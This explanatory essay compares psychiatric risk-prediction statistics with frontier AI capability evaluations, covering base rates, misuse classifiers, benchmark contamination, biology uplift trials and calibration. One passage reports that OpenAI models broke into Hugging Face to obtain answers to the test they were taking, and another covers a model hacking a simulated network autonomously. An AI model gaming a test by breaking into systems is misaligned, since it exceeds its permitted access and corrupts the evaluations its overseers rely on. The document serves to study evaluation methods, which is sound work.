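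Proxy tests and laboratory work can produce different results. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-step task. A developer relying on the written protocols alone could have reported a capability that novices could not yet use in the laboratory. The trial tested models from mid-2025, though, so its result may not hold for Astra.

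A positive rating can also mean only that the developer is unsure. When OpenAI first said that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, it had a few days of preliminary results and the opinions of experts. The firmer finding came 25 days later. The precaution proved right, but a developer that treats every unresolved doubt as a positive will have some false positives. Readers therefore need to know whether the developer observed the capability or could not rule it out.

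### Whether the capability will lead to a catastrophe

Nearly every adult patient is physically able to attack someone, so a hospital would learn almost nothing about future violence by testing for that ability. Testing a model's abilities is more informative, because lack of skill is one of the things that stops people from making biological weapons or breaking into power grids. But for harm to occur, someone must also want to cause it, get access to the model, get past its safeguards and succeed at every practical step, and the defences must fail.

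CSIS describes this as a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the rungs are the money, materials, expertise and access needed to reach it. A state laboratory already has most of these resources, while a lone novice has few. AI can help with coding or troubleshooting, but it can't supply enriched uranium or a trusted audience for propaganda. The same model can therefore bring a harm within reach for one actor and leave it far out of reach for another, so no single base rate applies to both.

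Fewer steps separate capability from harm in cybersecurity, where the whole operation can take place online and may not need a malicious person. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test they were taking. The break-in fell far short of the severe harm that OpenAI's framework covers, but it shows that the absence of anyone who wants an attack is not a dependable safeguard against one.

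A simple calculation shows how poorly we know the base rate. All the numbers are invented, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. In a given year, there is a 10% chance that a competent group sets out to cause a biological catastrophe, a 20% chance that it gets the help it needs from a model, a 5% chance that it makes the weapon, a 10% chance that it releases the weapon effectively, and a 30% chance that public-health defences fail. The product is 3 in 100,000. An expert could be wrong by a factor of three on any of these steps without being careless. If every guess is three times too low, the true figure is about 0.7%. If every guess is three times too high, it is about one in 8 million.

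Psychiatrists would settle the matter by following people up. A developer who tried to do that would have no catastrophes to count, so sensitivity would be zero divided by zero. PPV at least has a denominator, the number of models rated High. The six models from 2026 in the table are all rated High in biology, and none is known to have led to a catastrophe. If they were six independent trials, that record would be statistically compatible with any risk up to about 39% per model. But they aren't independent, the follow-up lasts only months, and the safeguards that each rating triggered may have prevented a catastrophe.

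Psychiatry's tools have a low PPV for suicide, but psychiatry has the advantage that researchers know roughly how low it is. Nobody knows whether a High AI capability rating has a PPV for catastrophe of 1% or one in a million.

Another difference favours capability thresholds. A single patient does not change how common suicide is, but a new model that gives millions of people a skill they lacked can raise the base rate of the harm. Past frequencies would then be a poor guide, even if there were enough data to estimate them, so a developer has good reason to watch the ability directly.

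### Setting capability thresholds from risk thresholds

Setting a capability threshold requires a judgement about how much risk of catastrophe is too much, and developers often leave that judgement unstated. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue for stating it as a risk threshold, which is a limit on the probability and size of a harm. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

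They propose that developers work backwards from such a limit:

1. Decide what probability of what harm is acceptable.
2. Build a risk model, which maps the routes from a model's capabilities to that harm.
3. Use it to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit unless the developer added safeguards, and make that level the capability threshold.

The developer then tests for the capability, which is much easier to measure than the risk. In medical terms, the developer estimates the prognosis once, when setting the threshold, and afterwards only has to diagnose.

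Basing capability thresholds on a risk limit set in advance would correct a fault that Koessler and colleagues saw in company policies in 2024, which mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and neglected how likely that was. Thresholds set without considering likelihood can be too strict, because malicious actors may lack access or society may have improved its defences. They can also be inconsistent. A company might unknowingly tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons because it worded one threshold more loosely. Expressing both as expected deaths or economic damage would expose the difference. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, just before a launch, that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

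Estimating the risk is difficult. Koessler and colleagues point out that there are few past incidents to draw on, and that companies and governments know different things. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on malicious actors and society's vulnerabilities. A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. A partial remedy is to ask different assessors about different steps, so that none of them controls the final number.

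The invented chain above shows how much depends on those estimates. Suppose a company will accept a risk of one in 10,000 a year, or 10 in 100,000. At 3 in 100,000, the model is below the limit. If one of the five guesses should have been three times higher, the risk is 9 in 100,000, which is still just acceptable. If two should have been, it is 27 in 100,000 and the company ought to add safeguards. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, and want companies to keep relying mainly on capability thresholds for now.

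The company also has to decide what baseline to measure the risk against. Cyberattacks happened before AI, so the company needs to estimate how much risk a model adds. Koessler and colleagues want that increase stated in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The baseline could be a world without AI or one that already contains competitors' models. If it includes competitors' models, each company could use the others' recklessness to argue that its own model adds little risk.

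The proposal makes a developer write down its guesses so that outsiders can dispute them one at a time, but it doesn't supply the missing base rate. Evidence can also improve the guesses about individual steps long before any catastrophe, because failed attempts, near misses and small attacks all show how often people try and where they get stuck. That seems reason enough to adopt the proposal, provided nobody mistakes the result for an observed rate like those attached to the VRAG's bands.

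### Whether a user is misusing the model

Once a model is in public use, its developer has to pick out the few people trying to do serious harm with it. This is the same problem psychiatrists face, but with a far lower base rate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning something terrible, and that it flags accounts with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity.

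| | Malicious | Not malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 100,000 | 100,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 99,899,900 | 99,899,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,999,900 | 100,000,000 |

The PPV is 0.09%, or about one malicious user per 1,100 flags. The likelihood ratio is 900, about nine times that of the hypothetical test that Pokorny thought was far out of reach. For most flags to be correct, the system could flag no more than about one innocent user in a million.

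The harm from a false flag depends on the response. A refused answer is a nuisance. But according to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, misuse can also lead to suspension and further investigation of the user, and in egregious cases the company may notify the police. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders do similar work. Before releasing Astra, it warned that its systems might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

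Companies publish more about how often their systems flag queries than about how often those flags are correct. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to block help with weapons of mass destruction. In December 2025 the system ran silently on real traffic to one of the Claude models. A first stage that uses little compute passed about 5.5% of traffic to a more thorough second stage. The system as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries (500 per million), down from 0.38% (3,800 per million) for an earlier version.

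There can't be more false flags than flags in total, so the new system's specificity must be at least about 99.95% per query, slightly better than in the invented example. But if flags fell at random, someone who sent 1,000 harmless queries would still have a 39% chance of getting at least one. In practice flags probably cluster, so that most people never see one and a virologist sees several. Cunningham and colleagues treat a lower flag rate as an improvement, which makes sense if most flags are false alarms, but the rate doesn't show how many were false.

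The two-stage design also raises the base rate for the second stage. If the first stage passes on 5.5% of the traffic, including nearly all the real misuse, misuse is about 18 times as common among the queries that reach the second stage. This helps a lot, but misuse that occurs in one query in a million would still make up only about one in 55,000 of those queries.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's safeguards on requests it had sorted in advance. With Astra, the safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 66.2% and 99%. Astra's safeguards missed fewer dangerous requests, but the likelihood ratio of a refusal fell from about 66 to about 18. If one request in 10,000 were dangerous (another invented figure), Sol would wrongly refuse about 150 requests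 for each one it rightly refused, and Astra about 570. Both numbers should be lower in practice, because benign requests in a biosecurity test are probably harder to tell from dangerous ones than ordinary traffic is. OpenAI may still have made the right trade, since one missed request could do far more harm than hundreds of wrong refusals.

OpenAI tests its misuse monitor in a similar way, on a mix of borderline real conversations, cases from its investigators and synthetic examples. Testers can use this set to measure how much of the misuse the monitor catches, but not its PPV in real use, because they chose how much misuse to include.

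The largest published numbers are for account bans. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Users appealed in 398,000 cases and won 42,000 of them. The edition covering the previous six months reported 1.45 million bans. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 4% in the second half of 2024 to about 11% in the first half of 2026.

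These figures don't give a reliable PPV. Anthropic reversed 0.4% of its bans in 2026, which suggests that 99.6% were correct, but about 3.5% of banned users appealed, and others who had done nothing wrong may have given up. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the ones people did appeal, only 89% were correct. That estimate may be too low, because the users who appealed may have been the ones with the best cases. A correct ban also isn't necessarily a case of dangerous misuse. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* page lists creating an account from an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban, alongside breaches of the terms of service and repeated violations of the usage policy.

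Better record-keeping would help, but it can't always show whether a ban was necessary. *Can AI Break the (Mathematical) Law?*, by the newsletter writer wildetruth, describes a Danish study of antibiotics for urinary infections, in which a laboratory result three days later showed whether each patient had needed the prescription. There is no such test for a banned account. If the user never harms anyone, the company's records won't show whether it stopped an attack or shut out a student.

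## Checking whether good validation results will hold

The calculations so far have taken a tool's sensitivity and specificity as given. Both come from validation studies, and if a study overestimates them, a PPV calculated from them will also be too high. The best check is external validation, which means testing the finished tool on people or in settings that weren't used to build it. Suicide researchers have rarely done this. AI developers have a similar problem with their tests, although the errors don't always lead to the same kind of mistake.

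### Why suicide models look better in the studies that built them

*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 167 statistical models. Their median AUC in the studies that developed them was 0.82, similar to that of models in other areas of medicine. But researchers had externally validated only 14 (8%). The review rated all 167 models at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the study could have distorted the reported accuracy, and gave the same rating to 27 of the 29 external validations.

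The external validation results look different when separated by outcome than when combined. The median AUC across all outcomes was 0.81, which on its own suggests that the models' performance barely dropped.

| Outcome | Median AUC in development | Median AUC in external validation |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Non-fatal self-harm | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Either of the two | 0.79 | 0.85 |
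| All models | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Models that predicted suicide and self-harm as a combined outcome made up 13 of the 29 external validations but only 40 of the 167 models, and their high scores raised the overall validation median. For suicide alone and self-harm alone, the medians were 0.06 and 0.12 lower in external validation than in development. The two columns cover different sets of models, so these gaps don't measure how far any one model declined. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found no clear decline in some of the validated models.

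A common fault was having too few cases. The median number of people who harmed themselves or died was 137, while the median number of candidate predictors was 150. The median model had fewer than two cases per candidate predictor, far below the rule of thumb of ten. If none of 150 predictors were related to suicide, seven or eight would still appear to be associated with it by chance at the usual 5% significance level. A model that includes them will do well on the patients who supplied the data and worse on everybody else, which statisticians call overfitting.

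Researchers can estimate how much a model has overfitted without finding new patients, either by holding some patients back or by rebuilding the model many times on resampled data. They did neither for a quarter of the models. For another 30%, they split the data once at random, which the reviewers considered inadequate. Some researchers used better methods but did not repeat every step in building the model, such as choosing the predictors, so the patients used for testing had already influenced it. Altogether, researchers did not fully account for overfitting in 63% of the models.

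Two-thirds of the models and validations had problems with missing data. In 12% of them, the researchers left out everyone with an incomplete record. If patients who leave an assessment early are at higher risk, for example, this excludes some of the people it is most important to identify. The most common fault, at 92%, was incomplete evaluation, usually because the researchers had not properly checked whether predicted probabilities matched observed frequencies.

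Some models also rely on information that no clinician could have. In several studies, researchers used each patient's records up to the first suicide attempt, or up to an arbitrary date for patients who never made one. A clinician can't select records this way without knowing when an attempt will happen. Other models distinguished hospital visits for suicide attempts from visits for other reasons. To use one, a clinician would have to know who was going to end up in hospital. More data won't fix these models, because using them would still require knowledge of future events.

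Seyedsalehi and colleagues found five models that ranked patients well and had adequate calibration in external validation, including OxMIS, which predicts suicide within a year among people with severe mental illness. They argue that the evidence does not support dismissing suicide models altogether. Spittal and colleagues concluded in the same year that machine-learning models were too inaccurate for deciding who gets treatment. The two conclusions conflict less than they appear to, because a model can rank patients well and still have a low PPV.

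Poor study quality is easier to fix than a low base rate. Of the external validations, 83% had enough cases, compared with 13% of the development studies. But outsiders can only validate a model they can run, and developers had not published enough detail to run 83% of the models. Researchers also used American data for 26 of the 29 external validations, so hospitals in other countries have little evidence that even the models that passed would work for them.

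### How choosing the cases inflates PPV

A study can report a misleading PPV even if the analysis is correct. In a case-control study, researchers select people who had the outcome and a comparison group who did not, so they decide how common the outcome is in the sample.

Edgcomb 2023, one of the studies in Spittal's review, tested a model on 600 children aged 10 to 17 treated in emergency departments, of whom 284 (47.3%) were self-harm cases. The model flagged about 243 of the cases and 26 of the other 316 children, so its PPV was 90%. In a group of 10,000 children with a base rate of 1%, the same model would flag about 86 of the 100 cases and 812 of the other 9,900 children. Its PPV would fall to 9.5%, although its likelihood ratio would still be 10.4.

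Two more studies from the same review, Cansel 2023 and Coley 2021, show this in real groups. Their models had the same likelihood ratio, but one study reported a PPV about 20 times the other's.

| Study | Share of sample who were cases | Likelihood ratio | Reported PPV | PPV at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edgcomb 2023 (case-control) | 47.3% | 10.4 | 90.3% | 9.5% |
| Cansel 2023 (case-control) | 45.0% | 6.2 | 83.5% | 5.9% |
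| Coley 2021 (cohort) | 0.7% | 6.2 | 4.0% | 5.9% |

A reader who has the likelihood ratio and a realistic base rate can quickly correct this kind of inflation. The choice of controls can cause an error that is harder to correct. Cansel 2023 compared people who had come to an emergency department after a suicide attempt with healthy people. Those two groups are probably much easier to tell apart than the distressed patients a clinician has to distinguish from one another. The likelihood ratio itself may therefore be too high, and only a new study with realistic patients can show by how much.

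### When a model has seen the answers

The closest equivalent of overfitting in AI testing is contamination, where a benchmark's answers appear in a model's training data and the model can score well by recalling them.

A hospital may trust an overfitted suicide model too much because the model looks more accurate than it is. Benchmark contamination makes an AI model look more capable than it is, which may lead its developer to add safeguards it doesn't need. Adding unneeded safeguards is usually the less serious mistake, but a developer that has caught one inflated score may be slower to believe the next high one.

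OpenAI had this concern about Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, so it built its second set from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra turned far more of these flaws into attacks that could run code of the attacker's choosing than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while writing much less text. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. These are the best evidence that its ability is real, because there was no existing answer for it to have memorised.

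Testing on the new set resembles temporal validation in medicine, in which researchers test a tool on later patients from the same hospital. All 20 flaws are in the same JavaScript engine, so a good result is weaker evidence about other kinds of software. Twenty tasks also leave a wide margin of error. A hypothetical model that solved 18 of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The set will also go out of date, because once details of the flaws are public, they can end up in the next model's training data.

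Developers can check for contamination directly. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of AI companies, and its report on members' practice, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, recommends verifying that the training data does not contain test data. It also recommends asking each question in several wordings. A model that knows the subject should still answer correctly when the wording changes, but one that has memorised the question may not.

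### From written biology tests to the laboratory

A benchmark is saturated when new models all score so close to the top that it can no longer distinguish between them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that the public biology benchmarks developers reported most often had all saturated quickly, including those designed to capture practical laboratory skills. Developers had published so little about most of their other biology tests that outsiders could not judge their quality.

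Anthropic could no longer use quick biology tests to argue that the risk was low, because models were scoring near the maximum. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous either, because a model that can answer questions about laboratory work may be unable to teach it to a beginner.

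Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude 4 models scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans contained far fewer critical errors. But the trials assessed only written plans. A 2024 laboratory pilot, with eight people and basic procedures, found no benefit from Claude. Both groups did surprisingly well, which suggested that hands-on experience might matter less than many people thought. Anthropic then co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, together with the non-profit Sentinel Bio.

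That study appears to be the 153-person trial that CSIS cited, since both organisations funded that trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of the time, without safety classifiers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a real laboratory, where they worked without instruction on harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

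Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6, so the trial did not show that AI makes no difference.

The interval is wide because very few participants finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% without and 27% with. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Rare outcomes cause the same difficulty in suicide research.

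AI looked more helpful when partial progress was counted. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and they grew cells successfully about six days earlier on average. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main result, but a modest benefit is still the most plausible reading.

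Models that outscored virologists on benchmarks did little to help beginners. This may be because experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice might not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

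Bad advice also contributed to the failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested wrong DNA fragments along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the hands-on step could therefore have been as high as 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

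Choosing the fragments is a task for a computer, and the AI models often got it wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect future trials to find a larger benefit. That seems likely, although users' results may not improve just because the models give better answers.

Newer benchmarks try to capture more of the difficulty of real laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because benchmarks built from figures in scientific papers may leave out failed experiments and ambiguous images. A suicide study with healthy controls has much the same weakness, because it leaves out the unclear cases.

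*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records behind 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria (range 34% to 48%). The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment. One-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge, which suggests that an expert who can supply the hint may gain more from the same model than a beginner would. However, the criteria reflect what the laboratory decided, so an agent with a different but equally good idea would lose marks.

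Even a large benefit in the laboratory would not translate directly into attacks. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Nobody can check that judgement yet.

### From a test network to a real one

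Cybersecurity tests can come much closer to the real task, because a tester can build a whole company network and let a model attack it. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran one such test and reported it in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Its staff built a simulated network called Zero Energy and had the network's security design reviewed. They did not deliberately leave a way in, whereas the designers of many hacking exercises plant a flaw for the attacker to find.

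GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network on all 12 attempts without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. But no security team was watching the network, the model's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave it a head start.

Turning the safeguards off is correct for a capability threshold, but it would be wrong to use the result to estimate what a member of the public could do with the released version. The test also has no defenders, which makes the task easier than attacking a well-run company, where staff might notice an intruder during a run of several hours.

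The head start is more like the suicide models' use of records up to the day of an attempt. It gave the model an advantage during the test that it might not have in real use, and we can't tell from the success rate alone how much this helped. The institute could find out by correcting the error and rerunning the test.

The number of attempts can also mislead. Twelve successes in 12 attempts statistically rule out a true success rate much below 74% on this network, but they are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 attempts were against the same one. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found a similar problem in suicide research, where some studies counted many visits by the same patient without accounting for how those visits were related. To learn how often Astra can break into well-protected companies, testers would need to try it on many different networks, even if only once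 or twice on each.

The result still supports OpenAI's Critical rating. Irregular had seen no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target, and Zero Energy partly fills that gap. Companies also have good reason to act before anyone knows how well the result carries over to real networks. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

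### When developers test their own work

The people who design a risk tool often also study how well it works, and they can profit from it by selling manuals, running training courses and appearing as expert witnesses. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) compared designers' studies of nine common tools, including the VRAG and the HCR-20, with independent studies, using data on 30,165 people in 104 samples.

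They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that the tool flags someone who later offends, divided by the odds that it flags someone who does not. The ratio was 6.22 in the designers' studies and 3.08 in the independent ones, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. If a tool flagged half of the people who do not later offend, it would flag 86% of those who do at the designers' ratio, and 75% at the independent one.

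This does not prove the designers did anything improper. They may have scored their own tools more carefully than an ordinary clinic would, in which case their results are accurate but hard for others to match. Only 12 of the samples came from designers, and 9 of those 12 concerned violent offending alone, compared with 39 of the 92 independent samples. The difference was also unclear when Singh and colleagues counted a moderate rating as low risk. A hospital choosing a tool should still expect results closer to the independent figure, since it will use the tool without the designers.

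None of the 25 studies by a tool's designers or translators disclosed that conflict of interest, although several journals required them to. The VRAG's developers had compared their own studies with those by other researchers and found similar accuracy, but they reported no statistical test.

AI developers routinely test their own models, and their interests are more mixed than those of someone selling a risk tool. A low rating lets a company avoid safeguards and delay, but the company can use a high one to advertise the model's capability. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release over its cyber capability, so companies don't always reach the convenient answer. Nobody can yet calculate an equivalent of the 6.22 and 3.08, because that would require many models that both the developer and an outsider had rated against the same threshold.

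Outside reviews can at least expose weak arguments. Anthropic's Risk Report for February 2026 concluded that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR reviewed that section with access to some unpublished material and found that the report did not adequately support the conclusion. METR also had significant concerns about the rigour of the argument and the interpretation of the results. The risk may still have been very low, but readers could not safely rely on Anthropic's assessment alone.

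A study whose backers have a stake in the result can be credible if the researchers limit their own ability to influence that result. Staff from AI companies helped design the laboratory trial, and an industry body part-funded it. But Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began and fixed their analysis plan before they knew who had used AI, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The funders had no authority over the design, and the result surprised many of the experts who had made predictions.

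### Which faults a developer can repair

Readers can look for signs of several of these faults in a published evaluation. Developers can fix some of the faults with money and effort, but others return with each new model.

| Fault | Sign to look for | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The score drops on new or reworded tasks | New tasks that the developer keeps private | Tasks based on public flaws go out of date |
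| Saturation | Successive models all score near the maximum | Harder and more realistic tasks | The new tasks may saturate as well |
| Too few tasks or people | Wide margins of error, or none reported | A larger test, with partial progress recorded | Rare successes still need very large samples |
| Written test stands in for practical work | Trials with people give weaker results than the test | Uplift trials | Newer models come out before the results |
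| Artificial conditions | No defenders, one target, or help that a real attacker would lack | Several varied targets with active defenders | Nobody can responsibly carry out a real attack |
| Developer tests its own model | No outside tester, or one with limited access | Independent testing and advance registration | The tester depends on the developer for access |

The delay before trial results come out is the hardest of these to shorten. METR reports that four new frontier models appeared while the laboratory trial was running. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year, but a company often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Money was a smaller obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a widely used set of written biology tasks (separate from LabBench).

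METR therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using the results to check the quick benchmarks that developers run on every model between trials. If the trials showed how much a model with a given benchmark score helps a novice in the laboratory, later scores would be easier to interpret. Medical researchers similarly check a cheap test against a slower but more reliable one.

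The plan allows a company to release a model first and strengthen its safeguards later if a trial shows that the model helps more than expected. METR accepts that this is reasonable only if misuse is unlikely in the meantime and the company can still change the safeguards. A company that has published a model's weights, the files needed to run it, cannot recall the copies, so a trial that shows a danger six months later will come too late.

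## Checking whether stated probabilities match what happens

Most of the accuracy figures so far describe how well a tool separates people at higher risk from people at lower risk. Some tools also give each patient a probability, which can be badly wrong even if the ranking is good. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose a tool gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% risk of harming themselves within a year. If the tool is well calibrated, about 100 of them will do so. If only 20 do, it has overstated their risk fivefold.

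An AUC can't reveal the error because it depends only on the order in which a tool ranks people. If a well-calibrated tool's predictions are all below 20%, multiplying each one by five doesn't change that order, so the AUC stays the same. A patient whose risk is 3% still ranks above one whose risk is 1%, but the doctor now sees 15% and 5%.

A well-calibrated tool can be useless. If 2% of a hospital's patients harm themselves and the tool gives every patient a risk of 2%, the probabilities match the outcomes, but they don't separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, so the tool's AUC is 0.5.

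### Calibration plots, intercepts and slopes

Researchers usually check calibration with a plot. They group patients by predicted risk, then mark each group's average predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the share who had the outcome on the vertical axis. If the predictions are right, the points lie on the diagonal. The tool overestimates risk where points fall below the diagonal and underestimates it where they fall above.

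Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, explain two numbers that summarise the plot. Both come from fitting a line to the log odds:

log odds of the outcome = a + b × log odds that the tool predicted

The intercept, a, shows whether predictions are too high or too low overall. Statisticians estimate it with the slope, b, fixed at 1. Its ideal value is 0, and a negative value means the tool overestimates risk. The slope shows whether the predictions are spread out by the right amount, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means predictions are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones, which is typical of overfitting. For example, if a is 0 and b is 0.5, a prediction of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) corresponds to a real risk of 75% (3 to 1), and a prediction of 10% corresponds to a real risk of 25%.

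Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the harm with two British models of heart disease risk, which other researchers had compared in two million patients. The models' AUCs were almost identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham score. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but the Framingham version overestimated risk. If doctors treated every man between 35 and 74 with a predicted ten-year risk above 20%, they would treat 206 in every 1,000 using the Framingham version, which had the higher AUC, and 110 using QRISK2.

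### Why suicide models overstate risk

*Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024) points out that researchers can't test the calibration of some older suicide scales because the scales don't produce probabilities. A score of seven on SAD PERSONS, for example, doesn't correspond to any stated risk. Statistical models do give probabilities, but researchers seldom checked them. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found a calibration check for only 15 of 167 models (9%) in the studies that developed them, and in 9 of 29 external validations (31%). Thirteen of the 15 development checks used a plot, but none of those plots came with an intercept or slope.

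Rebalancing the training data, a common technique, makes poor calibration almost certain. Suicide is so rare that a model can be right more than 99% of the time by predicting it for nobody. To prevent this, developers rebalanced the data for 41 models, for instance by duplicating the records of people who had the outcome or discarding many of the others. The outcome is then far more common in the data than in reality, so the model's predicted risks are too high.

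One study in the review, by Sanderson and colleagues, weighted each person who died by suicide 124 times as heavily as each person who did not. In theory, this multiplies the predicted odds by 124. A patient with a true risk of 1 in 125, or 0.8%, has odds of 1 to 124, so the weighting makes the odds even and the model gives a risk of 50%. Developers can largely correct this by recalibrating, which means adjusting the predictions until they match the real frequency, but they did so for only one of the 41 models. Such rebalancing also doesn't improve the ranking of patients by risk.

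External validations found calibration errors in some well-known models. Simon and colleagues' suicide models overstated risk by a factor of two to four for the highest 0.5% of predictions. Walsh and colleagues' model for predicting suicide attempts within 30 days had extremely poor calibration in both studies that tested it, though recalibration improved it in the second.

### How OxSATS and OxMIS performed

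OxSATS estimates the risk of suicide in the year after a patient receives hospital or specialist care for self-harm. Fazel, Vazquez-Montes and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of death by suicide following self-harm presentations to healthcare*, built it from Swedish records using 11 factors, such as age, sex, recent self-harm and recent psychiatric medication. They tested it on 15,649 patients from parts of Sweden not used to build it. OxSATS predicted about 193 suicides within a year and 178 occurred, an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.92, and the calibration slope was 0.86. The uncertainty ranges for both measures included the ideal value of 1, so calibration was adequate, though OxSATS tended to overestimate risk over the first six months.

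OxSATS predicted too many suicides when it was tested in England. Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide*, applied it to 16,130 people who had come to an Oxford hospital after self-harm. The tool still ranked patients well, with a c-index (a measure similar to the AUC) of 0.73, compared with 0.77 in Sweden, so a hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed the problem. OxSATS predicted about 186 deaths by suicide, but 106 occurred, a ratio of observed to predicted deaths of 0.57 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.69).

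The main reason was that suicide was rarer in Oxford (0.7%) than among the Swedish patients used to build the tool (1.0%). Oxford's records also lacked the medication data, so the researchers had to assume the Swedish average for everyone. The ratio also depended on how suicide was defined, and fell to about 0.4 when Lagerberg and colleagues left out deaths where intent was uncertain.

Recalibration brought the ratio to 1.00, but the researchers measured this on the same patients they had used to adjust the tool, which nearly guarantees that the totals agree. A test on later patients or at another English hospital would show whether the correction still works.

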